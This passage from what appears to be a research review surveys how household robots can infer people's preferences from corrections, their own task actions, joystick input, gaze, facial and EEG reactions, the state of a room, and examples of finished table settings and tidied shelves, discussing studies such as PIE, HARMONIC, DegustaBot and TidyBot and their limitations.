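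Participants did three packing tasks: protecting a fragile object from a heavy one, choosing how tightly to pack the objects, and grouping related objects. They used significantly fewer words with the voice agent for protection and grouping. Longer instructions were not associated with better packing overall. Packing quality was equivalent in the two conditions for tightness and grouping, but the study couldn't establish equivalence for protection.

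The difference in word counts is limited evidence of how people talk to machines. Participants had a card listing the commands that the voice agent accepted and could give it only one instruction, but they could talk to the expert freely until they were satisfied. People might say much more to a voice agent that could hold a conversation.

The tightness result also has a problem, because a robot could lose points for packing loosely when a participant had asked it to. The quality score depended only on the area of the triangle formed by the centres of the three objects, and a smaller area always scored higher.

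The researchers then rearranged the other two objects and had the robot apply what it had learned. Grouping got significantly worse after corrections through the voice agent. The robot had stored "group it with Object 2" as a direction and distance from that object, which did not always keep related things together in the new arrangement. As with the blue cup, the robot could store the wrong part of a clear correction.

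Eight of the 12 participants found the expert and the voice agent equally easy to use. Five considered the expert more reliable, three chose the voice agent, and four saw no difference. Kotapati and colleagues suggest that voice agents should show people how they have interpreted an instruction before the robot acts on it. This would help Ana catch a misunderstanding but give her one more thing to check.

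### How corrections do on the three tests

Corrections are strongly task-aligned. Ana moves her cup in her own dishwasher because she wants it somewhere else. The move shows that she prefers the new place to the robot's choice, but not that the new place is best. She may move the cup to the nearest acceptable gap, or leave a small mistake because fixing it isn't worth the trouble.

A single correction is easy for Ana to express if it means moving a cup, because that takes a second or two and she already knows how to do it. Pushing a robot arm also needs no special equipment or training, but people find it hard to change only what they intend. Many small corrections add up. With the starting accuracy that BLR-HAC achieved in the medium environment, Ana would have to move about three out of every ten dishes. If she also has to pick each dish for the robot, she may prefer to load the dishwasher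 herself.

Corrections are readily available in one sense, because people make them without anyone arranging a session. They also tend to come when the robot needs them. If Ana's preferences change in June, the robot will make mistakes again and she will correct it, whereas a robot that relies on questions has to determine when to ask.

But the robot has to make a mistake before anyone can correct it. It can't learn this way before it starts work, and a robot that makes too many mistakes at first may not get the chance to improve. As it gets better, it receives fewer corrections, so it learns rare preferences slowly. Some mistakes are also too serious to learn from. Ana can move a cup to another rack, but she can't undo the damage if the robot puts the wedding crystal through a hot wash.

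## Behaviour not meant as teaching: task actions, gaze and reactions

A robot can learn from corrections only after it has made mistakes, but Ana's behaviour is also informative when nothing has gone wrong. She does her own share of the work, looks at whatever she is about to pick up, and winces when the robot puts a glass too close to the edge of the table. She isn't trying to teach the robot, so this takes her no extra effort, but it is harder for the robot to interpret.

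### What a person's own share of the work shows

Suppose Ana and the robot set the table together. The robot fetches things from the cupboard, and Ana arranges them. If the robot has brought a plate and a bowl and Ana puts the plate down first, the robot can infer that she likes plates to go down before bowls. Next time, it can fetch the plate first.

Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, turn this idea into a method called PIE, which is short for "Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback". They assume that the person and the robot have fixed roles. Each has a reward with one part for getting the job done and another for doing it the way the person likes:

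*R*ₕ(*s*, *a*ₕ) = *G*ₕ(*s*, *a*ₕ) + γ*w* · *φ*ₕ(*s*, *a*ₕ)

*R*ᵣ(*s*, *a*ᵣ) = *G*ᵣ(*s*, *a*ᵣ) + γ*w* · *φ*ᵣ(*s*, *a*ᵣ)

The first line is for the human and the second for the robot. *G* is the reward for progress towards the goal in state *s*, and γ determines how much the preference counts compared with the goal. The features, *φ*, differ because Ana arranges things and the robot fetches them, but the weights, *w*, are the same in both lines. Anything the robot learns about *w* from Ana's actions therefore also applies to its own actions. It knows the goal and the features from the start, so it only has to learn the weights.

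PIE treats each of Ana's actions as a choice over everything else she could have done at that moment. She can also press a button to mark the robot's last action as acceptable or unacceptable. "Acceptable" implies that the action was better than the robot's other options, and "unacceptable" implies that one of the others would have been better. If *f*⁺ is the set of actions that a piece of feedback favours and *f*⁻ is the set it counts against, the likelihood of all the feedback so far is

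L(*w*) = Π [ Σ exp(β · *R*(*s*, *a*)) over *a* in *f*⁺ ] / [ Σ exp(β · *R*(*s*, *a*)) over *a* in *f*⁺ and *f*⁻ ]

The product, Π, runs over every piece of feedback. *R* is the human's reward when the feedback is one of her own actions and the robot's reward when it is a button press. Each kind of feedback has its own β. This is the choice model from the blue cup example, extended to feedback that favours several options at once. PIE starts from many random guesses at the weights and adjusts each guess to maximise the likelihood.

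A made-up example shows why Ana's own actions can be more informative than her complaints. Suppose five equally useful things have to go on the table. Ana wants one of them to go first, which is worth one point to her, and the robot considers each of the five equally likely to be the one she wants. Let β = 2 and γ = 1. If all five are in front of her and she picks up the plate, the probability that she wants the plate first rises from 20% to 65%. If the robot fetches the plate and she presses "acceptable", the probability rises by the same amount. But if she presses "unacceptable", the probability for the plate falls to 9% and the other four rise only to 23% each, so the robot learns very little about which one she wants first.

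But Ana's actions are informative only if she has a choice, and here the robot controls her choices. If it has brought only the bowl, she can't put the plate down first. She could wait or send the bowl back, but she might just put it down to get on with dinner.

PIE also assumes that people think only about the current step. Candon and colleagues consider this reasonable when each action is a substantial part of the task and brings its own reward, but not when the benefit comes much later. If Ana puts a trivet down early to save a space for the casserole, PIE might infer that she prefers to place trivets first.

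### Making pizza with a robot

Candon and colleagues tested PIE on making pizza. The robot passed ingredients from a storage area, and the person added them to the pizza or returned them. Both knew which ingredients the pizza needed. Six of the eight weights concerned the order of the ingredients, such as whether the cheese went on before the sauce, and the other two concerned how many ingredients the person wanted on the shared workspace at once. During the task, the robot pursued only the goal and did not try to follow the person's preferences.

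They ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, then had 21 people make three pizzas each with a real robot arm. The table shows the distance between the final estimated weights and the true weights, where zero is a perfect estimate. For the 21 people, it also shows how often a robot using the estimated weights would have acted against the person's preference.

| What the robot learned from | Error, simulated people | Error, real people | Conflicting actions, real people |
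|---|---|---|---|
| Button presses | 0.25 | 1.005 | 47% |
| The person's own actions | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both (PIE) | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36% |

In simulation, using both kinds of feedback was significantly better than using either alone. With real people, the differences in error between the three methods narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The only clear result was that the error from button presses was higher than the overall average (p = 0.037). Candon and colleagues did not compare the methods in pairs, and they advise caution. A robot that learned only from people's actions would have had slightly fewer conflicts than one that used both, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

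The errors were also several times larger with real people, who made fewer pizzas than the simulated people. The simulated people judged every robot action perfectly, whereas real people could choose whether to press a feedback button. A small tabletop robot sometimes reminded them to give feedback, because earlier work had found that people may give less of it as a collaboration goes on. Learning from people's actions has a practical advantage, because they keep adding toppings whether or not they remember the buttons.

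But the study may have made those actions unusually easy to interpret. Participants chose their preference from a set that the researchers had explained, and went through hypothetical situations to make sure they understood it. Ana sets the table without this preparation. The researchers also ran PIE on the recorded data afterwards, so no participant cooked with a robot that had learned from them.

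The choice of β also mattered in the simulations. When simulated people behaved fairly unreliably (β = 1) and the robot assumed they were very reliable (β = 10), its estimates were noticeably worse. The opposite mistake mattered less, as Ghosal and colleagues found for other kinds of feedback. A very low β also caused problems. At β = 0.1, the robot treated perfect button presses as close to random, and its error from them alone was 0.44. For the real participants, Candon and colleagues estimated each person's β from a practice pizza made with a basic preference, so PIE still needed a short calibration session.

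### Working out a goal from a joystick

People with limited use of their arms can steer a robot arm with a joystick to pick up a cup or a piece of food. Newman cites earlier research in which users of assistive robots strongly preferred to stay in control, even when this made the task slower. In shared control, also called shared autonomy, the robot works out what the person is reaching for and adds its own movement to theirs.

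Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, describe a standard way to do this. The robot has a list of possible goals, *g*, such as the cups on the table. For each one, it calculates *Q*(*s*, *u*, *g*), which is how good the joystick command *u* would be for reaching that goal from the current state, *s*. It then assumes that

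P(*u* | *s*, *g*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*, *u*, *g*))

This is the usual choice model with β = 1, except that the robot infers the person's goal instead of their weights. After each command, it updates the probability of every goal with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the robot's hand is halfway between a mug on the left and a glass on the right. The person can push the joystick either way, and a push towards the object they want is worth one point more than a push away from it. The robot puts the probability that the person wants the mug at 73% after one push to the left, 88% after two and 95% after three.

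The robot acts without waiting to be certain of the person's goal. It chooses the movement with the highest average value across all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. If the mug and the glass are both further forward, the robot can help by moving the hand forward before it has any idea which one the person wants.

Joystick commands therefore tend to be informative when the robot needs information. If every goal requires the same movement, the robot can help without knowing the goal. If the goals require different movements, the person will usually steer differently depending on which one they want. Aronson and Admoni prove a version of this for two goals. Once a wrong movement is costly enough, the robot's average loss compared with the best movement is at most

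*R*ₘₐₓ / (1 + exp(*R*ₘᵢₙ)/(*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of possible commands, and *R*ₘᵢₙ and *R*ₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest losses from a wrong movement. With five commands, the limit is 0.13 points if every wrong movement costs 5 points, and only 0.01 if every wrong movement costs 8. The costlier a mistake is, the less likely the person is to make it, and this outweighs the extra cost.

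The proof assumes that the person can give the best command, but the controls often prevent this. A robot's hand can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, but a joystick has only two axes, so people switch between modes that each control two of the six movements. Someone who wants the mug may start by moving the hand forward and tilting it, which they would also have to do for the glass. The robot could be moving the hand to the left during that time, but the joystick input doesn't show which object the person wants. Tracking where the person is looking would help.

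### HARMONIC: what people's eyes and hands do

*HARMONIC* (Newman, 2018) provides recordings for studying how people look and steer when they use a two-axis joystick to make a robot arm pick up pieces of food. The recordings cover 24 people, who did 20 trials each, and include about five hours of robot control. The robot gave no help in some trials and varying amounts in others. The data include joystick commands, the robot's position, video of both eyes, video from the person's viewpoint, an external view of the person, and muscle activity from an armband.

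Newman used trials in which the robot gave no help to look for patterns in how people coordinated their eyes and hands. He identified five:

| Pattern | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Looks around the scene while barely moving the joystick |
| Pursuit | Steers the robot and follows it with their eyes |
| Correction | Glances from one place to another and back while steering |
| Mode switch | Presses the button that changes which movements the joystick controls |
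| Toggle | Taps the joystick in short bursts while watching the robot's hand |

He labelled these patterns for ten people and discarded the data from two of them because too much of their eye data was missing. He then trained neural networks to recognise the patterns. Always guessing the most common pattern would have been right 24% of the time. The best network using only gaze was right 56% of the time, the best using only the joystick 69%, and the best using both 70%.

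Gaze therefore carried information about what people were doing, but almost none that the network couldn't get from the joystick. The study's design partly explains this. Mode switches, which made up 22% of the examples, were defined only by a button press, and the best joystick network received the current control mode as an input, so it should have had little trouble recognising them. In cleaner, computer-generated data, the best networks scored 92% with gaze, 90% with the joystick and 97% with both. Gaze may add more if robots can measure it more accurately or combine it better with other signals.

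When Newman tested a network on people it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell to about 60% on average, ranging from 46% to 70% between people. For a network that recognised only basic eye movements, such as fixing on a point or jumping to another, accuracy fell only from 71% to 69% on new people. So people seem to move their eyes in similar ways but differ in how they coordinate looking with steering.

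Newman concludes that robots need to learn representations of behaviour that are specific to each person. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only eight people. Each network was trained on seven of them and tested on the eighth, and training data from hundreds of people might have included someone similar to the person tested.

The patterns also describe how people steer, not how they like things done. Someone who taps the joystick in short bursts probably doesn't want the robot to move that way when it works alone. Newman found that a robot may have to learn how to interpret each person's behaviour, which is a separate problem from learning their preferences and has to come first.

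### Whether gaze makes the help better

Gaze should help because people look at things before they reach for them. In one study that Aronson and Admoni cite, people making sandwiches looked at the target in 87% of their reaching movements. In *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, Aronson, AlMutlak and Admoni (2021) found that gaze predicted people's goals better than their control inputs did. But a better prediction improves the robot's help only if it arrives when the joystick input isn't informative.

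Aronson and Admoni tested this with 12 people, who steered a laboratory robot arm from home to pick up one of two cups. The arm started halfway between the cups, and the handles faced different ways, so the robot had to move sideways and rotate its hand differently for each one. Participants usually began with movements that were the same for both cups. The robot predicted their goal from the joystick, from gaze, or from both, and each person did four trials with each version.

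With both signals, gaze identified a cup within the first 20 seconds in 21 of 47 trials. People finished these trials faster than those with the joystick alone, and had to steer for less of the time. As the theory predicts, the robot started to help earlier with the sideways movement but not with the forward movement.

Aronson and Admoni sorted the trials afterwards by when the person looked at a cup, which makes the comparison less reliable, because people who looked early may also have been more decisive or more practised. In the other 26 trials, gaze identified a cup late or not at all. Across all the trials, adding gaze to the joystick did not significantly improve the time taken, the amount of steering or people's opinions of the robot.

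Gaze alone was clearly worse than the joystick. In 35% of the trials that used gaze, the system detected no look at either cup. People often watch the robot's hand instead, and they can use peripheral vision or remember where the cups are.

Mistakes were worse than missing data. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the robot moved towards it. They then had to look at that cup and the robot's hand to avoid a collision, and the robot treated this as more evidence that they wanted it. When the robot relied only on gaze, even pushing the joystick fully towards the other cup didn't change its prediction. One participant compared it to holding on to "a slimy eel". Some people gave up and picked up the cup the robot had chosen.

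Participants could hardly have avoided this problem by controlling their gaze, since most did not know it affected the robot. Eight of the 12 noticed nothing, and only one correctly identified both versions that used gaze. This is good evidence that their gaze was natural, but it also means they couldn't tell why the robot was behaving badly.

One remedy is to show people what the robot has inferred. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) tested augmented-reality displays of the robot's intended goal and path. The displays made the robot more predictable and people more willing to hand over control. Another remedy, which Aronson and Admoni suggest, is to use gaze for an early guess and ignore it as soon as the joystick becomes informative.

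Gaze would be harder to interpret in a kitchen with dozens of objects. It becomes less precise when objects are close together, as cups in a cupboard usually are. The robot also can't tell from a glance what role an object plays. If Ana looks at a vase while the robot is carrying a plate past it, she may want the vase moved, or she may only want the robot to avoid it.

### Facial reactions

Where someone looks does not show whether they approve of what they see, but their facial expression might. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2020) describes gestures, facial expressions and vocal reactions as an abundant source of information that people provide without extra effort.

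Cui and colleagues first train a neural network to learn how people's reactions relate to how well a task is going. A robot or software agent then uses the network to turn new reactions into a reward, from which it learns the task. To train the network, they recorded the faces of people watching an agent do a task imperfectly. Because they knew the task's real reward function, they could match each reaction to how good or bad the event was.

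The trained network could rank events in the task from recorded reactions. It also improved the agent's behaviour using live reactions, and it could evaluate a robot arm's movements in a different task. This last result is the most useful for homes, because a robot is unlikely to have training data for every chore.

However, everyone in the study was watching for success at a task the researchers had set. A robot could use the same method to notice that it has dropped a plate, since almost everyone would react to that. Personal preferences are harder to detect this way, because Ana may not react visibly when the robot puts her glass on the right, particularly if she has come to expect it. The participants also had nothing to do but watch, whereas Ana might have her back to the robot while she chops onions, and her tears would be caused by the onions rather than by anything the robot did.

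A robot that sees a real reaction still has to work out what caused it. If the robot carries a mug past the laptop, puts it on the wrong shelf and bumps the cupboard door, all within two seconds, Ana's wince could be a reaction to any of the three. If she winced because she remembered an unpaid bill, the robot should learn nothing from it.

### Brain signals

By measuring brain activity, a robot could detect some reactions that don't show on a person's face. When someone sees a robot make an error, their brain tends to produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect this response with electrodes on the scalp, and the person doesn't have to do anything to produce it.

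*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses this response as a reward. A neural network estimates the probability, *p*, that the person has seen an error from two seconds of their EEG. The robot receives a reward of 1 − *p*, in addition to rewards for finishing the task and penalties for hitting things. If *p* is 0.9, for example, the reward is 0.1. Many earlier methods only distinguished error from no error, so they treated a doubtful signal like a clear one.

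They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. They compared it with two robots that received no EEG. One received only a reward for success and penalties for collisions. The other also received hand-designed rewards for staying close to an ideal path. The success rates in the last third of training were as follows.

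| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% |
| Success and collisions, plus EEG | 39% |
| Success and collisions, plus hand-designed rewards | 54% |

Kim and colleagues describe the EEG robot's performance as comparable to that of the robot with hand-designed rewards. The gap of 15 percentage points between them could be due to chance, because results varied so much between runs, but it is still large. The EEG robot's paths were no more efficient than those of the robot that never succeeded. Kim and colleagues argue that this is expected, since people prefer a robot to keep a safe distance from objects even if the path is longer.

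The experiment can't show whether that is what people wanted, because nobody watched the simulated arm. During training, the researchers replayed EEG from an existing dataset, recorded while 12 people watched a different robot violate their expectations, so the recordings couldn't reflect anyone's opinion about how close this arm should come to the cereal box. The experiment does show that a robot can learn from a signal as noisy as real EEG, provided the signal is about the right thing.

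That is still a useful result, because the signal is very noisy. The network was usually right about 70–90% of the time, but for some people it was barely better than chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiment, reports that robots generally learned better when the network was more accurate, but that a network only somewhat better than chance was often good enough.

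This may be less true of a robot that is already good at its job. Suppose the network is right 80% of the time, both when there is an error and when there isn't, and the robot makes five errors in every 100 actions. The network will detect four of the errors, but it will also report errors in 19 of the 95 actions that were fine. Only four of its 23 reports, or 17%, will be correct. A robot that changed its behaviour after each report would mostly be unlearning things that Ana liked. (The same applies to any detector of facial reactions with similar accuracy.)

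### From a goal or a reaction to a lasting preference

A joystick command or a glance can reveal a person's current goal. A wince or an error-related potential is an evaluation of something that has just happened, and neither this evaluation nor the goal is a lasting preference.

To infer a preference from goals, the robot has to observe many goals and find what they have in common. Suppose someone uses a robot arm to fetch either a blue or a white mug every morning. If they always chose blue and the robot always identified their goal correctly, it would need five mornings to infer that a preference for blue was at least ten times as likely as no preference (with β = 2 and a preference worth one point). If it identified the goal correctly only 70% of the time, it would need nine mornings on which it inferred blue.

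Observing the person on more mornings would not show which mug they prefer if the white mug was always in the dishwasher, or was harder to grasp with a robot arm. The reason for the choice matters if the robot has to choose the mug itself, but not for shared control, which only has to get the hand to the right mug.

Evaluations have the opposite problem. They concern the robot's behaviour, which is closer to what a preference is about, but they don't indicate what would have been better. A wince is like pressing PIE's "unacceptable" button, which in the five-object example left the robot with four almost equally likely explanations. Such reactions are also less reliable than a button press. An error-related potential shows that the robot did something the person didn't expect, and people can be surprised by things they like. If Ana's robot put her glass on the left for the first time, her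 brain might respond as if the robot had made an error.

The actions a person takes in their own part of the task come closest to revealing a preference directly, because the person chose them over others that would also have worked. The robot can use what it learns to choose its own actions if the same preference weights apply to both of them, as PIE assumes. That assumption may not hold if, for example, Ana puts the heavy plates on the table first because her arms get tired, since the robot has no need to copy her.

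A robot can also combine these signals. Ana's wince might alert the robot to a problem, and her gaze might show that it concerns the glass. If she then reaches for the glass and moves it to the left, the robot has a correction and no longer needs to guess. Candon and colleagues suggest adding signals such as corrections and language to PIE. None of these studies tested such a combination on household preferences.

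### Sensors, calibration and the three tests

A person's own actions are strongly task-aligned because the person is doing the task for themselves, as when Ana sets the table for her own dinner. Joystick commands are too, although they partly reflect the limits of the joystick. Gaze is less reliable because people's attention wanders. Reactions are task-aligned if the person is paying attention to the robot, but a robot that washes up while everyone is in the next room gets no reactions.

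All these signals seem easy to express, because people produce them without trying to teach. Steering a robot arm takes considerable effort, but someone who needs the arm is already making that effort. The recording equipment adds extra work. For HARMONIC, the researchers calibrated the eye tracker before each recording by having the participant look at a marker, and they checked it again between conditions. Aronson and Admoni's sessions took up to two hours, including setting up and packing away the equipment. Their task was still easier than one in a kitchen would be, because participants looked at a screen with a fixed view.

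The need for sensors also makes most of these signals much less available than they first appear. HARMONIC has muscle data for only about a fifth of its trials, because the recording software often failed to start. Its eye video is over 90% complete, but researchers were there to make the equipment work. Kim and colleagues' data came from a cap with 32 electrodes, which hardly anyone would wear for household chores.

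Smart glasses may be a more realistic way to measure gaze at home. In *GAZELOAD*, Karbouj, Gaaloul and Krüger (2026) recorded 26 people who wore them while doing assembly tasks with two robot arms. They used measures such as pupil size and how widely people's gaze was spread to estimate how mentally demanding the work was, rather than their preferences. They also recorded the light level, since lighting can affect these measures. A household robot that used the same glasses would have to work out whether a change in Ana's eyes came from her preferences, the difficulty of the task or a change in the lighting.

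A camera is enough for facial reactions, and most household robots will have one. But people may not want it pointed at their faces. Only ten of the 24 people in HARMONIC have unedited external video that the researchers can release. For another 13, the released video has blurred faces, and for one person there is no video to release. The collection does include tracked points on the faces of all the participants, which might preserve some of their expressions. (Cameras that record a home all day raise larger privacy problems.)

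Observing task actions requires the least additional equipment, because a robot that works alongside someone already has to track which objects the person has moved. Task actions are also available in every session, as long as the person and the robot share the work. If Ana's robot becomes good enough to set the whole table by itself, it will no longer have her task actions to learn from.

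## Finished arrangements and recordings of everyday life

A robot with no task actions to learn from can still get information from the state of the home. Ana's mugs are on the lower shelf because somebody put them there, and the crystal bowl on her hall table is unbroken because everyone who walks past is careful not to knock it off. Both facts are evidence about what she wants, and the robot can collect them on its first day, without waiting for her to correct its mistakes.

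### What an unbroken vase shows

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for learning people's preferences from a single look at a room. In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. A robot that takes her literally will break the vase. But Alice has been moving around the room and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it.

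An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it if she has walked past it more often. Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 5% chance of breaking it on each walk past, and someone who does care has a 0.1% chance. If the robot starts out considering the two equally likely, the probability that Alice cares rises to only 51% after one walk that leaves the vase intact, but to 62% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

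The robot didn't see any of those walks, so it has to consider everything Alice might have done before it arrived. The probability of finding the room in state *s*₀, if her preference weights are *w*, is

P(*s*₀ | *w*) = Σ P(past | *w*)

where the sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that ends in *s*₀. The robot calculates the probability of each past with a version of the usual choice model in which people plan ahead, and with its knowledge of how actions change the room. It then searches for the weights that make the observed room most likely. At each step of the search, it treats every possible past as a demonstration and works out how that demonstration would change the weights. It averages these changes, giving more influence to the more probable pasts. Finally, it adds the weights it has learned to those for the task Alice set, so that both the door and the vase count.

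Shah and colleagues tested this in five small simulated rooms, comparing a robot that inferred preferences with one that penalized any change to the room's features. In one room, the second robot broke a toy train to stop it from moving. The robot that inferred preferences left the train alone, because the train's position didn't explain anything Alice had done. This robot could also learn that she wanted something done. When it found a battery missing and the train still running, it inferred that she wanted the train to run, and it put in the next battery.

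The robot failed in a room where the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned almost nothing about it and broke it on the way to its own goal. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the possible starting points would have taken her past it. The same failure could happen with wedding crystal at the back of a high cupboard, which is intact partly because nobody goes near it. But a robot that considered why someone had put the crystal there might still work out that it was precious.

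The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been in the room. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates what she wants done. For example, two apples in a basket suggest an interest in apples if she has been there for ten minutes, but not if she has been there all week.

A harder problem is that a household robot using this method tends to treat the room's current state as the one Alice wants. If it arrives just after dinner, it may infer that she likes dirty plates in the sink. The robot needs a way to tell a finished arrangement from one still in progress, and it can't do that from a single look.

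The method also needs a complete model of how the room works and a list of features, which the researchers wrote by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models. The software reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from one state, but that state came from a simulated expert who performed the skill perfectly, and few kitchens are in a state that informative.

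### DegustaBot: learning from finished tables

If a person says when an arrangement is finished, the robot can look at several finished examples and make another like them, without having to reconstruct what happened earlier. In *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried this with table settings, using vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The results below come from Newman's thesis, which extended that work.

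The researchers paid 199 people in the United States $4 each for a 20-minute online task. Participants saw a picture of an empty table and chose from 125 pictures of objects, 25 each of plates, cups, forks, knives and spoons. They dragged at least three objects onto the table, rotated them as they liked, and stopped when they were satisfied. Each person did this five times after a practice round, which produced 995 settings. The model received up to four of a person's settings, including the order in which they placed the objects, and had to produce the fifth.

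Vision-language models are not good at giving exact coordinates, so in one version of DegustaBot, the researchers drew a labelled grid over the table and asked the model which squares each object would cover. They took the average centre of those squares as the object's position. They also showed the model numbered pictures of the objects so it could choose a fork by its number.

To score a setting, they slid and rotated the whole prediction until it fitted the person's real setting as closely as possible, then measured the remaining distances. The result is the root mean squared deviation (RMSD):

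RMSD = min √[ (1/*N*) Σ ‖*x*ₙ − *R*(*y*ₙ − *g*)‖² ]

*x*ₙ is where the person put object *n*, *y*ₙ is where the model put it, and the minimum is over all rotations *R* and shifts *g*. If a plate, a fork and a knife are off by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04 after fitting, the RMSD is about 0.035. Positions run from 0 to 1 across the picture, so an error of 0.1 is roughly a tenth of its width.

This measure doesn't penalize a setting that is slightly too far to one side, which seems reasonable. But it can be too lenient. If the fork, plate and knife are evenly spaced in a row and the model swaps the fork and knife, turning the row around removes the error completely, even though the swap might matter to a left-handed person.

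The version with the grid had an average error of 0.173 with no examples, 0.109 with two and 0.100 with four, so most of the improvement came from the first two examples. The model was much worse at choosing objects. It picked exactly the right one 3.7% of the time with no examples, 9.0% with two and 8.9% with four. Choosing at random from the 25 objects in the right category would succeed 4% of the time. An exact match is a strict test, because some participants may have wanted any blue plate, or a different plate each time. Still, a robot that had learned someone's preferences in dishes should pick the right object more often than this.

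### Comparing the model with people

Newman compared several versions of DegustaBot with other ways of producing the fifth setting. The best version combined labelled pictures with short code snippets listing the earlier placements. The table shows how often each method's error was below each of three thresholds.

| How the setting was produced | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
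| Participants restoring their own setting after the researchers disturbed it | 12.3% | 78.7% | 92.0% |
| Copying one of the person's earlier settings | 5.9% | 58.6% | 74.5% |
| Best version of DegustaBot | 4.1% | 48.3% | 66.6% |
| Other people who saw the same four examples | 1.0% | 43.2% | 66.9% |
| Copying the participant whose settings looked most similar | 0.2% | 5.2% | 18.2% |

The model did about as well as people trying to match a stranger's taste. That is a respectable result, but these people had no reason to be especially good at it, and someone who lives with Ana would probably do better.

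Copying an earlier setting beat both the model and the other people. Newman points out that copying had an unfair advantage because it used the exact positions of the objects, while the model had to work them out from pictures. The result also suggests that participants arranged their tables in much the same way each time. If Ana does too, her robot could save one good table and reproduce it. It would need to generalise only when something changed, such as when she served soup instead of steak. This experiment didn't test such changes. Copying another participant worked badly, which fits the idea that table settings vary more between people than they do for the same person.

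To find out how much error people would accept, the researchers asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that each setting was their preferred one, then changed the setting and asked again. They counted the changed setting as acceptable if the rating fell by less than 20 points. When the changes were random, 71% of people accepted errors below 0.01, but only 30% accepted errors below 0.05 and 17% accepted errors below 0.10. When the changes were structured, at least 96% accepted them at every threshold.

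An error of 0.10 could therefore be fine or ruin the table, depending on which way things moved. The original paper, which had only an earlier version of the test, claimed that half of the model's settings would be acceptable to at least 20% of people. This is a modest claim, and Ana cares about whether she finds her own table acceptable.

Newman used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may be better at judging positions. Giving the model the table's current state after each placement also helped, raising the share of settings with errors below 0.05 from 44% to 50% in a text-only version.

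### How natural is a table on a screen?

Newman calls these data naturalistic, and they are in the sense that nobody told participants what to prefer, whereas many of the experiments on requested feedback assigned people a preference. The participants also made complete arrangements instead of answering questions about them.

But the participants set the tables because the researchers asked them to, and nobody was going to eat there, so the data are ex situ by the definitions used here. The participants chose from 125 unfamiliar objects and had no washing-up to do afterwards, whereas a real table also reflects which plates were clean and how late dinner was. They set a table five times in about 20 minutes, which might have made their settings more alike than they would be on five different evenings. The data show what a robot could learn from photographs of finished tables if a household's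 tables are as consistent as these.

### From a few placements to a rule

A robot tidying a room usually needs to know only which drawer or shelf to use for each object. *TidyBot*, by Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), learns this from a few example placements. For example, a user says that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer and dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. A language model summarises these examples as the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then applies the rule to clothes the user never mentioned.

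Writing down the rule first makes TidyBot more accurate. In 96 written test scenarios, it chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects, compared with 78.5% when the language model went straight from the examples to its answers. With no examples, it had only common sense to rely on and was right 45.6% of the time. Rules written by people raised accuracy to 97.5%, so the model's summaries were good but not perfect. Sometimes it just listed the examples again, or merged the top and bottom drawers into "drawers".

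The rule also makes recognition easier, because the robot only has to tell light clothes from dark ones, not identify every garment. On a real robot, the image classifier was right 95.5% of the time when it chose from the rules' categories, but only 52.3% of the time when it chose from the names of all the objects in the tests. The robot put away 85% of the objects correctly, and all the failures came from finding, recognising or handling objects rather than from applying the preference.

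The researchers wrote those preferences themselves, though, which made them clear-cut. In a separate survey, 40 people preferred TidyBot's placements in 47% of cases and those of the strongest alternative in 19%, but they were judging how well the placements fitted the written examples, not how well they would suit their own homes. TidyBot also relies on the user to type the examples, so in this form it learns from an explicit specification. A robot could get the same examples without asking by looking at what is already on the shelves.

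Ramachandruni and Chernova tested this with arrangements they had collected from 72 online workers. A version of TidyBot that learned from one of a person's earlier arrangements put 44% of objects where the person had. Their own method, ContextSortLM, reached 59%. It writes rules for all five of the person's earlier arrangements, merges them into one record in which an object can have several valid places, and takes into account what is already on the shelves.

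The drop from 91% to 44% doesn't show that TidyBot fails with real people, because the objects, furniture and tests were all different. The scoring was also strict. If Ana keeps peanut butter on either of two shelves, a robot that knows this would still be marked wrong half the time. When 108 online raters compared the methods, they tolerated most reasonable variations. They objected more to unrelated objects in places with a specific purpose, such as the vegetable drawer.

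Finished shelves also contain mistakes. A coffee mug that someone left in the fridge can mislead ContextSortLM, which can't distinguish an accident from a habit. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) covers a related case, in which the robot has to decide whether an object belongs in the furniture at all. A language model generated the test homes, so it isn't clear how well the method would work in Ana's home.

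If Ana shares her kitchen, the way the shelves are arranged may not show anyone's preference. If she wants the mugs by the kettle and her flatmate wants them by the sink, the mugs might end up in a cupboard halfway between that suits neither of them. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a room as the work of several people with different goals, but they didn't test this.

### Recordings of people doing chores

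A photograph of a finished table doesn't show whether the plate went down before the bowl. DegustaBot had the order only because the website recorded it. A video would show the order, how people hold things, and what they do when something goes wrong.

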